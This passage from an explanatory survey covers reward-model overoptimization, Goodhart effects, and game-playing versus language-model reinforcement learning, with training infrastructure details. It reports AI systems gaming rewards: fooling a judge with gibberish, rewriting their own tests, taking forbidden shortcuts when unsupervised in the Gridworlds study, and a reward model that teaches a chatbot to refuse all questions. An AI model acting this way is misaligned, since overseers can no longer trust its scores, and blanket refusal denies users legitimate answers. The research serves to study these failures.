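Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Both depend on the optimisation method and the reward model.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 147 answers. Beyond that, using the proxy to choose from more answers selects worse ones. At d = 4 the entire gain would be gone, but this would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

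The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, where the gold score is about 1.8 and the KL divergence is about 20. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning moved further from the original policy than best-of-n did for a comparable gain. The same KL divergence can therefore represent very different amounts of optimisation.

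Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score held up under more optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

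Scores for individual prompts are much noisier than the averages. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

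Gao and colleagues think two effects shape the curves. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that happens to be high. When the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. The true score still rises, however, so this effect cannot explain why it eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

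The formulas can also be used to estimate how much a developer gains by replacing the reward model during training. If reinforcement learning covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. In the example above, four stages would add about 2.5. This assumes that α and β are the same in every stage and that the distances covered in each stage sum to d. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

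These experiments used older language models, from the GPT-3 family. Their gold standard was also a reward model, so they could not capture cases in which human raters are fooled. Later work has confirmed the main pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as the true score, it found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

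The fall can be much steeper when a checking program gives the reward. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a deliberate loophole. The proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and reached zero after two.

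Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selecting among finished answers, in which the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The pattern depends on which errors the optimisation reaches, so Gao and colleagues' formulas are better used to predict results for similar reward models than treated as a general law.

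### Sudden changes in more capable agents

Game-playing agents showed overoptimization before these experiments with language models. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a 2018 study of agents that learned Atari games from a frozen reward predictor. In games including *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents eventually got high predicted scores but low actual ones.

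Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit rewards more. They wrote nine imperfect rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to Covid, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained policy networks of different sizes and, in some tasks, also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. For five of the nine imperfect rewards, the true reward fell as capability increased. In four of those cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

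In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted a short average commute but rewarded the agent for a high average speed. The agent controlled cars trying to join a highway. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the more numerous drivers on the highway never had to slow down, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

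A developer who had tested only small networks would have had little reason to distrust this proxy. Measuring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not reliably reveal the problem either. In most of the environments, the two were strongly positively correlated, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. The speed reward was an exception, since its correlation with the true reward was negative.

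Greater capability sometimes raised the true reward as well as the proxy. In *Riverraid*, the true reward was the game's score, and one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving longer and shooting less. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

These were small networks that learned one simulated task from scratch, and evidence from language models is less consistent. Rogero reports that more capable models exploit more on some coding benchmarks, with exceptions for particular model families, and less on another. He does see a clear trend towards more sophisticated exploits. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, simple test environments from 2017, for language models. It concludes that exploitation is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models, and that better exploration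 alone may not solve it. More capable models can reach more exploits, but as the worked example suggests, they can also get enough reward from honest work for it to compete with exploiting.

### When a few errors are enormous

The harm a proxy does also depends on the size of its largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, which can have a light-tailed or heavy-tailed distribution. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially as their size grows. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly, so a single enormous error can outweigh everything else.

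Suppose a policy gains 10 in average reward by occasionally producing a rollout with a huge reward error. An error of 1,000 has to appear in 1% of rollouts, but an error of 100,000 only in 0.01%. The table compares the KL divergence from the original policy in two cases. In the heavy-tailed case, the original policy's chance of an error of size t or more is 1/t². In the light-tailed case, it is exp(−t).

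| Size of the error | Share of rollouts | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

When the error in the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same reward while staying ever closer to the original policy. It behaves as before in almost every rollout, so its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies can reach any average proxy reward, however high, while being no more useful than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty therefore cannot by itself guarantee a good result.

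If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach an arbitrarily high true value.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. When one model scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the rewards roughly followed a normal distribution. An automated search for high-scoring strings of tokens also found none that would raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised it by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These findings are reassuring about those reward models, but Kwa and colleagues' favourable result requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that this holds.

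El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the error's tail. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the true value, the correlation between the two measures among the highest-scoring results first approaches zero and then becomes negative.

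If errors and true value are related, the weight of the errors' tail is not enough to predict the damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In that case, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster.

A pass-or-fail reward cannot have a heavy tail, because no error is larger than 1. The exploit in the worked example still takes over, because it earns a reward of 1 every time, while an honest attempt sometimes fails. Limiting the reward can prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it doesn't remove a reliable exploit.

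### When the reward is exact

When a Go program is rewarded only for winning and its designers want wins, the reward has no errors for training to find. Rad and colleagues analyse the equivalent case for a language model, in which the grader never makes a mistake. They find that the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero, as long as the policy sometimes gives a correct one. If it never does, it learns nothing, so an exact reward prevents exploitation but does not guarantee success.

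The software that applies the rules also has to be correct. Some of Pan and colleagues' *Riverraid* agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting. If designers wanted a Go program that beginners enjoy playing against, a reward for winning would be another proxy.

Even a program with an exact reward can rely on a score that is wrong. AlphaGo could not follow every line of play to the end, so it used a value network to help estimate its chance of winning from a position. These estimates can be too high, especially for positions unlike those in training. A program that searches for moves with high estimates will tend to choose some that the network overrates, much as best-of-n sampling picks answers that a reward model overrates.

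If the network overrates a position that keeps leading to losses in training, it learns to give that position a lower value. Errors are most likely to survive in positions that rarely come up in self-play, and an opponent who can steer the game into one of these may beat the program even though its reward was correct.

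## The claim that lessons from games carry over to language models

Many of the people who trained game-playing systems went on to train language models. Ioannis Antonoglou, a founding engineer at DeepMind, worked on AlphaGo and its successors and later led RLHF for Google's Gemini models. Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now its president, took part in its Dota 2 project. Noam Brown researched poker programs before he worked on o1, OpenAI's first major reasoning model. When people with this background say that the lessons of games carry over, they may mean any of four things:

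1. The algorithms that trained game players also train language models.
2. The engineering carries over, including the practice of scaling up whatever works.
3. Experience of designing rewards for games helps in designing them for language models.
4. The methods that removed game players' weaknesses also protect against reward exploitation.

Most of what these veterans say supports the claims about algorithms and engineering, but some of them are among the sharpest critics of the claims about rewards. Their examples of successfully removing weaknesses come from games, where the rules determine who has won.

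### The algorithms

In *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Antonoglou's main example is PPO. He points out that its developers worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and that OpenAI then used it for ChatGPT's RLHF. He also mentions MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns its own model of a game's rules and that YouTube has used to compress video.

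AlphaGo and Gemini were also trained in a similar order. AlphaGo first imitated human Go players and then improved through reinforcement learning, and Gemini went through reinforcement learning after first imitating text from the internet. Misha Laskin, who led reward-model training for Gemini and founded the company Reflection AI with Antonoglou, makes this comparison in Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* (2024).

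For some years, many researchers saw the imitation stage as a flaw. AlphaZero learned Go from random play and became stronger than AlphaGo. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says this focus on learning from scratch helped the GPT approach go unnoticed. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games were "a misstep". His own project at OpenAI was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started without any knowledge of language, so it almost never found a reward to learn from.

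In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman traces the computer skills of OpenAI's model Astra to a 2015 plan to train an agent on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse. He thinks the approach has now become useful. Karpathy says this took so long because such agents must be built on a pretrained language model. Laskin agrees that reinforcement learning needs an agent that already completes some of its tasks, even if only 13% of them.

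Search carried over to language models only as a general idea. Brown recalls that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds before each move, and that it was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to play instantly. Reasoning models also do better with more time. But AlphaGo used that time for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves and which Brown says doesn't work even in poker. o1 instead reasons in text, which suits many kinds of problem.

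Self-play has a similar limit, because in theory it is guaranteed to lead to optimal play in competitive games, but most uses of language are at least partly cooperative. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tried it on the negotiation game Deal or No Deal, whose scoring they could make competitive, cooperative or something in between. Over several rounds, the models played against themselves and learned to imitate a filtered selection of the games. Their scores rose to 14 to 17 times the original level, and they also did better with human partners and opponents. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes self-play on strictly competitive games as a way to improve a model's general reasoning.

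Self-play can therefore train language models without its usual guarantee, but these games all have rules for scoring the result. If two copies of a model discussed somebody's medical symptoms, there would be no such rules, and neither copy would get feedback on whether the advice was right.

The evidence that algorithms carry over from games to language models is strong, but it does not suggest that language models are less prone to reward exploitation. PPO trains a system to increase whatever reward it is given, so its success in both settings is a reason to expect the same failures in both.

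### The engineering

In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Szymon Sidor, one of the leaders of the Dota project, described the work as mostly engineering with algorithms the team had already implemented. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Brockman says that Dota was where OpenAI first saw that adding computation kept improving results. The project started on 16 processor cores. Brockman remembers coming back to the office each week to find that the team had doubled the scale and performance had doubled too.

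He also learned how to manage such a project. At first he set dates by which the system should beat particular players, and the team missed the first one. Setting dates for running experiments and adding features worked better, because the team could control those.

Antonoglou draws the same lesson about scale from AlphaZero, where larger networks and more games reliably produced a better player. He says developers can "exchange compute for intelligence" if they define the reinforcement learning problem correctly. That condition is the part of his claim that matters most for exploitation. More computation made AlphaZero better at winning, which DeepMind wanted, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, more optimisation eventually made the answers worse. Laskin calls that paper "very underrated" and regards overoptimization as the fundamental problem in training language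 models after pretraining.

Developers who apply the lesson about scale to a proxy reward need a rule for when to stop, and games gave them little practice in finding one. Brockman says measuring progress was almost as important as making it. The Dota team could measure its progress by arranging a match against a professional. A team that trains a model to give good advice has to rely on human judgements, which are slower to collect and can share the errors of the reward model.

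### The design of rewards

Laskin thinks the most important difference between games and language models may be that language models lack a "ground truth reward". In his view, the earlier work on games showed that success is more or less guaranteed when such a reward exists. When training relies on a reward model instead, he says, the policy soon becomes clever enough to find flaws in the reward model.

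His example is a chatbot that stops answering questions. Suppose its developers want it to decline certain sensitive requests, so they train the reward model on examples of polite refusals labeled as good. If they leave out examples of sensitive questions that deserve an answer, the reward model may learn that refusing is always good. The policy then learns to earn a high reward by never answering anything.

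Every label in this example is correct. The developers' mistake was an omission, and it is harder to see than the one in CoastRunners, where anyone could read the scoring rules and notice that they gave no points for finishing. A reward model may have billions of parameters, and it contains no written rule that rewards refusals.

Laskin adds that a better algorithm wouldn't help much. A chess player who judges positions badly gains nothing by looking ten moves ahead. Similarly, a language model that searches more thoroughly for high-scoring answers will exploit a poor reward model before it finds anything interesting.

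Karpathy contrasted language models with games in a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it predicts only what human raters will like. He asked what the equivalent of winning a game would be for summarising an article, telling a joke or answering a vague question about installing software.

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy described a team that was using a language model as a judge to score solutions to mathematics problems. The average reward suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this text had appeared in the judge's training data, and the judge gave it full marks. Karpathy thinks that training against such a judge may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. This is a rule of thumb from experience, and the safe number surely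 depends on the judge and the size of the steps. He also called reward functions in general "super sus" in posts reported by The Decoder in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*.

Some techniques for designing rewards carry over to language models. The Dota team added rewards for events that usually lead to victory, and developers of language models would similarly like to reward good intermediate steps. But choosing such rewards is easier in Dota, because players know that collecting resources helps and the result of the game shows whether the extra rewards were well chosen. Karpathy says that laboratories have tried using language models to score partial solutions, which brings back the problem that the judge can be fooled.

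### How far checkable tasks restore a game-like reward

RLVR, in which a program checks the result, gives some language tasks a reward that resembles a game's. The reward is automatic, takes few resources to compute, and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Karpathy's statements reflect the method's rise. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had convincingly shown full reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he says coding agents have made dramatic progress and can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. He says this is because programs can check the work, for example with unit tests, and because businesses will pay for it, so most developers focus on it. He still considers writing much harder to judge.

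A checking program restores the reliability of a game's reward only as far as the check covers what people want:

| Task | What determines the reward | What can go wrong despite a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go to win | The result under the rules | Nothing, if the software applies the rules correctly |
| Writing a formal proof | A proof checker's verdict on every step | The theorem, as stated, is not the one that somebody wanted |
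| Solving a mathematics problem | A match with the known answer | The reasoning is invalid but reaches the right answer |
| Writing a program | The results of unit tests | The program fails on other inputs or is impossible to maintain |
| Giving advice | A reward model's score | The advice sounds good and is wrong |

Laskin also mentions the gap between passing unit tests and being correct. This gap is smallest in programming contests, where the aim is to pass the judges' tests. Hunter Lightman, who worked on o1, recalls that the model kept using a strange method to solve one practice problem for an international contest. OpenAI's competitive programmers struggled to see why, but the method worked. In a contest, a strange method that works is no more suspicious than AlphaGo's move 37, but it might concern a company that had to maintain the code for ten years.

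Even when the check is good, training a language model lacks two other features of games. A Go program can generate as many new games as needed, each with a reliable result. By contrast, according to the description of *SPIRAL*, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on people to prepare problems with answers and to design rewards for each domain.

The other missing feature is a barrier between the player and the scoring system. A Go program can only place stones, but a coding agent often works on the same computer as its tests. The small models that Wu and Tang trained learned to rewrite their tests. Antonoglou says that the real world is messier and less bounded than even the most complex games. He expects software to be easier than robotics because a computer is still a contained environment, but containment helps against exploitation only if the grader is outside that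 environment.

### The defences

AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol, the fourth. In that game, it evaluated Lee's unexpected 78th move as a mistake and its own position as winning, and it responded poorly.

Antonoglou says that the team then collected such errors into a benchmark and tried several ways to remove them. The most effective was to extend its existing approach with a larger network, a better design and more self-play, which eventually led to AlphaZero. The team didn't need human experts, because its own program was already the best available source of good games. According to Antonoglou, the blind spots went away.

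Brockman tells a similar story about an early Dota system that played one-on-one. At a tournament, it lost a game to a professional who used an item that was not in its training. The team stayed up until four in the morning to add the item and start a new training run. The new version looked broken at first because it took damage it could easily have avoided. But when a semi-professional player moved in to kill it, he lost, because it had learned to bait its opponents. The team combined this version with the old one, which was better at the start of a game, and the combined system beat the top player.

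In both cases, the weakness was in the player, and lost games exposed it. But when a language model exploits a reward model, it gets a high score, so more training of the same kind makes the problem worse. The remedy from Go works for language models only if something also corrects the grader, or if the grader is exact, as a proof checker nearly is.

Correcting the judge is a less lasting fix than correcting the player. Karpathy says the obvious fix for the "dhdhdhdh" case is to add that text to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge has new weaknesses. He thinks these probably become harder to find with each round but isn't sure. Even in games, the success may have been less complete than the story suggests, since Antonoglou says his team learned that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

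### A direct test with AI Safety Gridworlds

Giving language models the problems that researchers designed for game-playing agents is a better test of the claim than interviews, which can show what experienced people believe. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published by Jan Leike and colleagues in 2017, is a set of nine small games in which an agent moves around a grid. Five of them have both an observed reward, which is used to train the agent, and a hidden score, which measures what the designers want.

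| Game | Task | Behaviour that the hidden score penalises or fails to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal | Taking a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present to punish it |
| Boat Race | Complete laps of a track | Going back and forth over one rewarded tile |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomato plants | Using a bucket that makes every plant look watered |
| Safe Interruptibility | Reach a goal past a tile that may shut the agent down | Disabling or avoiding the off switch |
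| Sokoban | Push a box aside to reach a goal | Pushing the box where nobody can retrieve it |

In the other four games, the reward is correct, but the agent faces other difficulties. Island Navigation has dangerous water, and Distributional Shift changes the layout after training. Friend and Foe includes other agents that may help or hinder the agent. In Whisky Gold, the agent can take a drink that makes its later moves mostly random.

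In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao turned these games into text. At each step, a language model receives its recent moves and the grid as a pattern of characters, then chooses up, down, left or right. The prompt leaves out any goal, reward or safety rule to keep models from recognising a famous test and reciting the safe behaviour.

They first tested four models without further training: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, "Instruct" and "Thinking". In Absent Supervisor, all four had a much higher observed reward than hidden score. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. In Tomato Watering, it averaged 13.3 and 3.4, while Qwen3-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both. The models did well in three of the four games with a correct reward, but all had negative averages in Distributional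 Shift.

A good hidden score didn't always reflect good judgement. Qwen3-Thinking scored 41.3 in Safe Interruptibility, close to the maximum, because it misread the interruption tile's symbol as an object it could collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had collected the object.

These results are weak evidence of reward exploitation, because the models received neither a goal nor a reward and had to guess the aim of the game. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-Instruct, in one sentence, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which suggests that much of its failure came from confusion about the task. They stress, however, that the stronger Qwen3-Thinking reached 48.4 without any instruction, so a capable model can work out the task.

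The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the games. The table gives the results of the two larger models in the two games with a hidden score. The scores after training are approximate.

| Game and model | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
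|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |

The 7B figures for Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs because the third stalled. Both 14B runs stopped early for lack of money. The smaller models also took the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, with hidden scores near zero. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step back and forth over one tile, much as OpenAI's boat circled in its lagoon.

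The gap between the two scores was small or absent before training and grew during it. The models learned to exploit the games, but they also got better at playing them. Hidden scores rose in all four rows of Çağatan and Zhao's own results, by more than 60 points in Absent Supervisor, although they conclude that training fails to improve hidden performance.

In Boat Race, the trained models earned about 22 points of observed reward by going back and forth. Qwen3-Thinking, which completed laps, had earned 24. The exploit therefore earned no more than completing laps, and the models seem to have settled on it because they found it first. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure. In their view, a language model can interpret the grid well enough to go straight to the nearest reward, so it never tries the alternatives. The very low scores before training are hard to reconcile with this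 explanation, since they don't suggest much initial skill.

Island Navigation shows that a policy can get stuck even when the reward is correct. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. This ended the game quickly and avoided further penalties of one point per step, so it scored better than wandering without finding the goal. One 14B run learned to reach the goal, but others did not. Models of all sizes did learn to solve Distributional Shift.

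Çağatan and Zhao then tried to make the models explore:

- **Finer credit.** A variant of GRPO called GiGPO compares different actions taken from the same position, so that it can credit individual moves. It made no difference in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation.
- **Prompts.** They told the model to value unexplored areas and to consider moves that look worse at first. It explored more at the start, but once it came across the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, it settled on it as before.
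- **Longer memory.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two, so that it could notice its own repetition, did not help.
- **An entropy bonus.** This standard technique from game-playing agents rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. A weight of 0.01 changed nothing important, and a weight of 0.1 made the model produce nonsense.

Every run also included a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01. It didn't prevent the exploits, but Çağatan and Zhao never varied it, so a stronger penalty might have had a different effect.

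This result is discouraging for the claim about defences, but its scope is narrow. Two remedies from game-playing research, entropy bonuses and finer credit for individual actions, failed on games built for that research. However, all the remedies targeted exploration. Çağatan and Zhao didn't correct the reward in Boat Race, for instance by rewarding only completed laps. They also trained no conventional game-playing agent for comparison, so the experiment can't establish their claim that language models fail to explore in a different way from earlier agents. They propose testing tool-using and coding agents next.

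## Training infrastructure from game simulators to language models

Published descriptions of training systems show that game-playing systems and language models share a bottleneck. If the machines that compute updates wait for every rollout to finish, they sit idle much of the time. Developers in both fields therefore generated rollouts and computed updates at the same time on separate machines, and then had to deal with rollouts from a policy that was already out of date.

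### How OpenAI Five trained

In OpenAI Five's system, rollout workers ran the Dota 2 games on CPUs. They sent each situation to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs), which ran the policy network and returned the actions. A second pool of GPUs, the optimisers, computed updates to the network's parameters. After every 32 gradient steps, the optimisers published a new version of the parameters to a central store, and the first pool fetched it from there.

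The run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but restarts and reversals left about 180 days of training. Berner and colleagues report that it used 80,000 to 172,800 processors to run the games, 500 to 1,440 GPUs to run the policy and 480 to 1,536 GPUs to update it. Each group accounted for roughly 30% of the cost.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the agent's experience. By April 2019, the optimisers had published about 220,000 versions, one after every 32 batches of one to three million time steps. Each time step covers 0.133 seconds of play. If the system used each time step about once, it learned from roughly 30,000 to 90,000 years of play, counted from one team's side.

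### Surgery on a running agent

Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game during those ten months, and the team kept changing its own code. Restarting training after each change would have cost too much, so the team developed tools, which it called surgery, to adapt the network to the new setup while preserving the agent's skill. The team used them successfully more than twenty times, and it moved to a new version of the game eight days before beating the world champions.

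The simplest operation adds units to a layer of the network. Suppose two units output 3 and 5, and the next layer computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. A new third unit gets random incoming weights and might output 7, but its outgoing weight starts at zero, so the result is still 11. Training then moves that weight away from zero if the new unit is useful. New observations, such as the time until certain creatures appear, also entered the network with a weight of zero.

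Doubling the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder because these units feed back into one another. With weights of zero, the new units would all have stayed identical, while large random weights would have disrupted the agent's play. The team used the largest random weights that didn't noticeably lower the agent's skill.

No choice of starting weights can preserve an agent's behaviour when the rules or the available actions change. When the team first let the policy decide when to "buy back" a dead hero, the policy made worse decisions than the script it replaced, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused the action. The team learned to introduce such a change in a small share of games, raise the share slowly, and go back if the agent's skill fell.

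Berner and colleagues list the reward structure among the things they changed during the run. In August 2018 they also removed some observations that they labelled "cheating". Surgery couldn't easily delete parts of the network, so some obsolete inputs stayed in place, set to constant values.

### Rerun and the cost of surgery

After the championship match, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final versions of the game, network and code. Training took two months and about 20% of the computation that OpenAI Five had needed. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

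Rerun used a final setup that the team had spent the previous ten months working out, so the team could not have started with it. Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. Surgery therefore saved much time, but the agent trained with it levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun. This is a single comparison, and Rerun also used a simpler schedule of training settings, so surgery may not explain the whole difference.

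The order of changes also mattered. Rerun had access to an item called Divine Rapier from the start, and using it could send the agent into a feedback loop that lowered its skill. OpenAI Five had not shown this problem. The team suspects this was because they had added the item later in its training, when each hero's reward already fully counted its teammates' results.

While debugging a failed operation, a member of the OpenAI Five team accidentally discovered that the agent played better with 128 parameters set to zero. These parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment with the reward. The changed agent won about 55% of games against the unchanged one. The team believes that training had missed the improvement because the training reward was about the same either way, even though the agent won more often. This is a small measured gap between the agent's proxy reward and its true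 objective.

### Stale rollouts

A training game could take two hours. Early in the project, workers played whole games before sending any data, so some data was several hours and thousands of gradient steps old when it reached the optimisers. Updates from this data were often "useless or destructive". In the final system, workers sent data every 256 time steps, or about 34 seconds of play, and continued the same game while the policy machines switched to newer parameters.

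Berner and colleagues define staleness as the number of versions between the policy that generated the data and the policy that learns from it. When they added an artificial delay, a staleness of about eight versions slowed training significantly, even though this was only a few minutes. They aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1. Reusing data also slowed training, which took about twice as long when the optimisers used each piece two or three times.

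A synchronous run, which avoided staleness by using only fresh data, improved about as much per update as the normal system but took nearly three times as long to reach the same skill. These tests covered roughly the first week of training, at an eighth of Rerun's scale.

### IMPALA and V-trace

OpenAI Five's team dealt with staleness mainly by keeping it low, but DeepMind had already developed a way to correct for it. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) describes a system in which many "actors" play and a central "learner" computes the updates. An actor copies the learner's latest policy, plays a fixed number of steps, and sends back the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability it gave each action. By the time the learner uses this data, its policy may be several updates ahead.

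IMPALA processed 250,000 frames per second with 500 processors and one GPU. A3C, an earlier method in which each worker computes its own updates, processed 6,500 to 9,000 frames per second on a single machine.

IMPALA's correction, V-trace, reweights old data to estimate what would happen under the current policy. Let μ be the actor's policy and π the learner's. V(x) is the value network's prediction of future reward from state x, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount on later rewards. V-trace gives the value network this new target for state x_s:

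v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) · (c_s · … · c_(t−1)) · ρ_t · [r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t)]

ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π(a_t | x_t) / μ(a_t | x_t))

c_t = min(c̄, π(a_t | x_t) / μ(a_t | x_t))

The sum runs over the steps that the actor sent, starting at s. The expression in square brackets measures how much better a step turned out than the value network predicted. The weight ρ_t adjusts for how likely the current policy is to take the same action, and the product of the c terms adjusts for how likely it is to have taken the earlier actions that led there. V-trace truncates both kinds of weight, capping them at ρ̄ and c̄.

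In an example two-step game with no discount, a final reward of 1 and both caps set to 1, the value network predicts 0.5 at the start and 0.6 after the first move. The actor chose the first action with probability 0.2, and the learner would now choose it with probability 0.4, a ratio of 2. For the second action, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.15, a ratio of 0.5.

| Method | Added for step 1 | Added for step 2 | Target |
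|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Full weights | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 1.1 |
| V-trace | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.8 |

Full weights give a target of 1.1, which is more than anyone can earn in this game. They give the correct target on average over many games, but individual targets vary widely, and the variation grows with the number of ratios multiplied together.

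Truncation reduces this variation but introduces a bias, because V-trace then evaluates a policy between the actor's and the learner's. If the actor picks one of two actions 20% of the time, the learner picks it 60% of the time and ρ̄ is 1, V-trace estimates the value of a policy that picks it 33% of the time.

### The same design for language models

*LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes a system that Meta built to train its Llama models. One group of GPUs generates answers while another updates the policy, and the system copies the largest model's new parameters between them in about two seconds. The paper compares this system with a synchronous one in which both jobs share the same GPUs.

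| Parameters | Synchronous step | LlamaRL step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 22.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 2.5 times |
| 70 billion | 82.3 seconds | 20.7 seconds | 4.0 times |
| 405 billion | 635.8 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 10.7 times |

Overlapping the two jobs accounts for only part of the largest speedup. Separating them also let the developers spread each copy of the model over fewer GPUs and generate text with lower-precision arithmetic. Without the lower precision, the 405-billion-parameter model took 100.5 seconds per step, a 6.3-fold speedup.

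LlamaRL weights each token by min(π/μ, ρ), with the cap ρ usually between 2 and 10. Training on more complicated mixtures of data was sometimes unstable without these weights. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with them did about as well on mathematics as one trained synchronously. Wu, Wang and colleagues reported speedups for much larger models but did not make this quality comparison for them.

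PPO needs a further adjustment, since it uses the old policy both to correct for who generated the data and to limit how fast the policy changes. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separated the two. Their decoupled PPO maximises the average of

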